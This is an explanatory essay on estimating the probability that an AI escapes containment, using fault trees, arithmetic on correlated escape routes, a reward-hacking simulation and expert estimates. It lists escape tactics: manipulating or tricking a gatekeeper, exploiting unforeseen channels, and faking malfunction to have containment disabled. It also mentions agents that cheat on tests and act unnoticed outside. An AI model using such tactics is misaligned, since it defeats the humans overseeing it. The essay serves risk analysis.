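Nuclear engineers face a similar problem, since they can't prove that a reactor will never melt down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of such a disaster. A fault tree starts with the disaster at the top and works down to its possible causes. An AND gate means all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means one is enough.

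Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a seed AI that becomes superintelligent and causes a global catastrophe. Near the top, AND gates connect six conditions:

- An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People build a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
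- Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

The first three give the AI a decisive strategic advantage, and the last three lead it to use that advantage catastrophically. Preventing any one of the six would prevent this kind of catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" more broadly than Bostrom uses "boxing". It includes other AIs that hold the first one back and limits on self-improvement. In their model, containment fails only when the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, so an escape by an AI too weak to take over would not count as a failure.

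The tree divides containment failure into a failure to limit the takeoff and a failure to contain the resulting superintelligence. Barrett and Baum first connect these with "or" but then explain them as if they had written "and". If each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of containment failure would be 36% with "or" and 4% with "and". "And" makes more sense, because if the takeoff limits hold, there is no superintelligence to contain.

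In Barrett and Baum's fault tree, superintelligence containment fails if the developers never use it or if the AI escapes. They take three ways to escape from Bostrom's book: persuading or tricking a gatekeeper, using a means of interaction that the designers didn't foresee, and pretending to malfunction so that people disable the containment. They give no probabilities for any part of the tree.

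### Adding up the routes

An OR gate can turn several small risks into a large one. Suppose a box has six independent escape routes and each has a 5% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^6, or about 26%. At 1% each, it is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. Completely sealing one of the 5% routes lowers the total only from 26% to 23%.

These figures also need a time period. If 26% is the risk for one year and nothing changes, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%.

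Independence is doubtful, because one gain in capability could open several routes at once. An AI that became much better at modelling people, for instance, could both persuade a guard and fake a convincing malfunction. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI turns out to be highly capable, in which case each route works with a probability of 50%, and that otherwise none of them works. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the combined figures change:

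| Event | Independent routes | Routes that depend on capability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of six routes works | 26% | 9.8% |
| At least one works after the project seals three | 14% | 8.8% |
| The AI gets past three layers of defence, each with a 5% chance of failing | 0.01% | 1.25% |

The total in the first row falls because the successes are concentrated in the same few cases. But sealing half the routes now hardly helps, and three layers of defence are a hundred times as likely to fail together. A project that wrongly assumed independence would overestimate the danger from having many routes, but it would overestimate the protection from its layers far more. If the project then learned that its AI was highly capable, the chance that at least one route worked would rise to 98%. A superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, so the right-hand column is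 probably the better guide.

### Who has grounds for a number?

Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps fail, but there are no such records for containing a superintelligence because nobody has ever done it. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, add that the classical methods for estimating failure assume people can identify the possible failures in advance. That assumption fits AI poorly, and Bostrom's routes even more so, since one of them consists of whatever the designers failed to think of.

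The closest thing to a numerical estimate of containment failure is for present-day agents. In *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) simulated a chain of five steps, from cheating on a test to affecting an outside organisation unnoticed. The simulated runs ended in an outside incident 2.5% of the time with weak controls and 0.3% of the time with strong controls of every kind.

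Ozer and colleagues chose the inputs by judgement and warn that the percentages apply only inside their model. They also changed all the coefficients at random by up to 25%, 300 times, and the strong controls came out best every time. That was almost inevitable, because they assumed every control reduces the risk. The simulation is more useful for how it treats capability. Greater capability raises the chance of four of the five steps, which makes those steps depend on each other.

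Survey estimates are larger, but they cover different events. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. Criminals could cause that much damage using an obedient AI that never escaped containment.

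The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of an AI doomsday at 10% to 20%, but he has also said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026). *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used words instead of a number, calling the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". That judgement covered the models in use in the summer of 2025, not a superintelligence.

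So nobody has good grounds for a figure like 26%, or for a reassuring one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and recommends trying to estimate how likely each promising control method is to succeed. This is easier than estimating the chance of doom because researchers can test some of the methods separately, for example by measuring how often trained guards break a rule.

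Governments may not need an exact figure to decide whether to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) proposes that they should act on even a 5% chance of the worst case. To keep the total chance of escape below 5%, six independent routes would each need a chance below about 0.85%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 350 independent escape attempts on each route, all unsuccessful, by systems as capable as the one to be contained.
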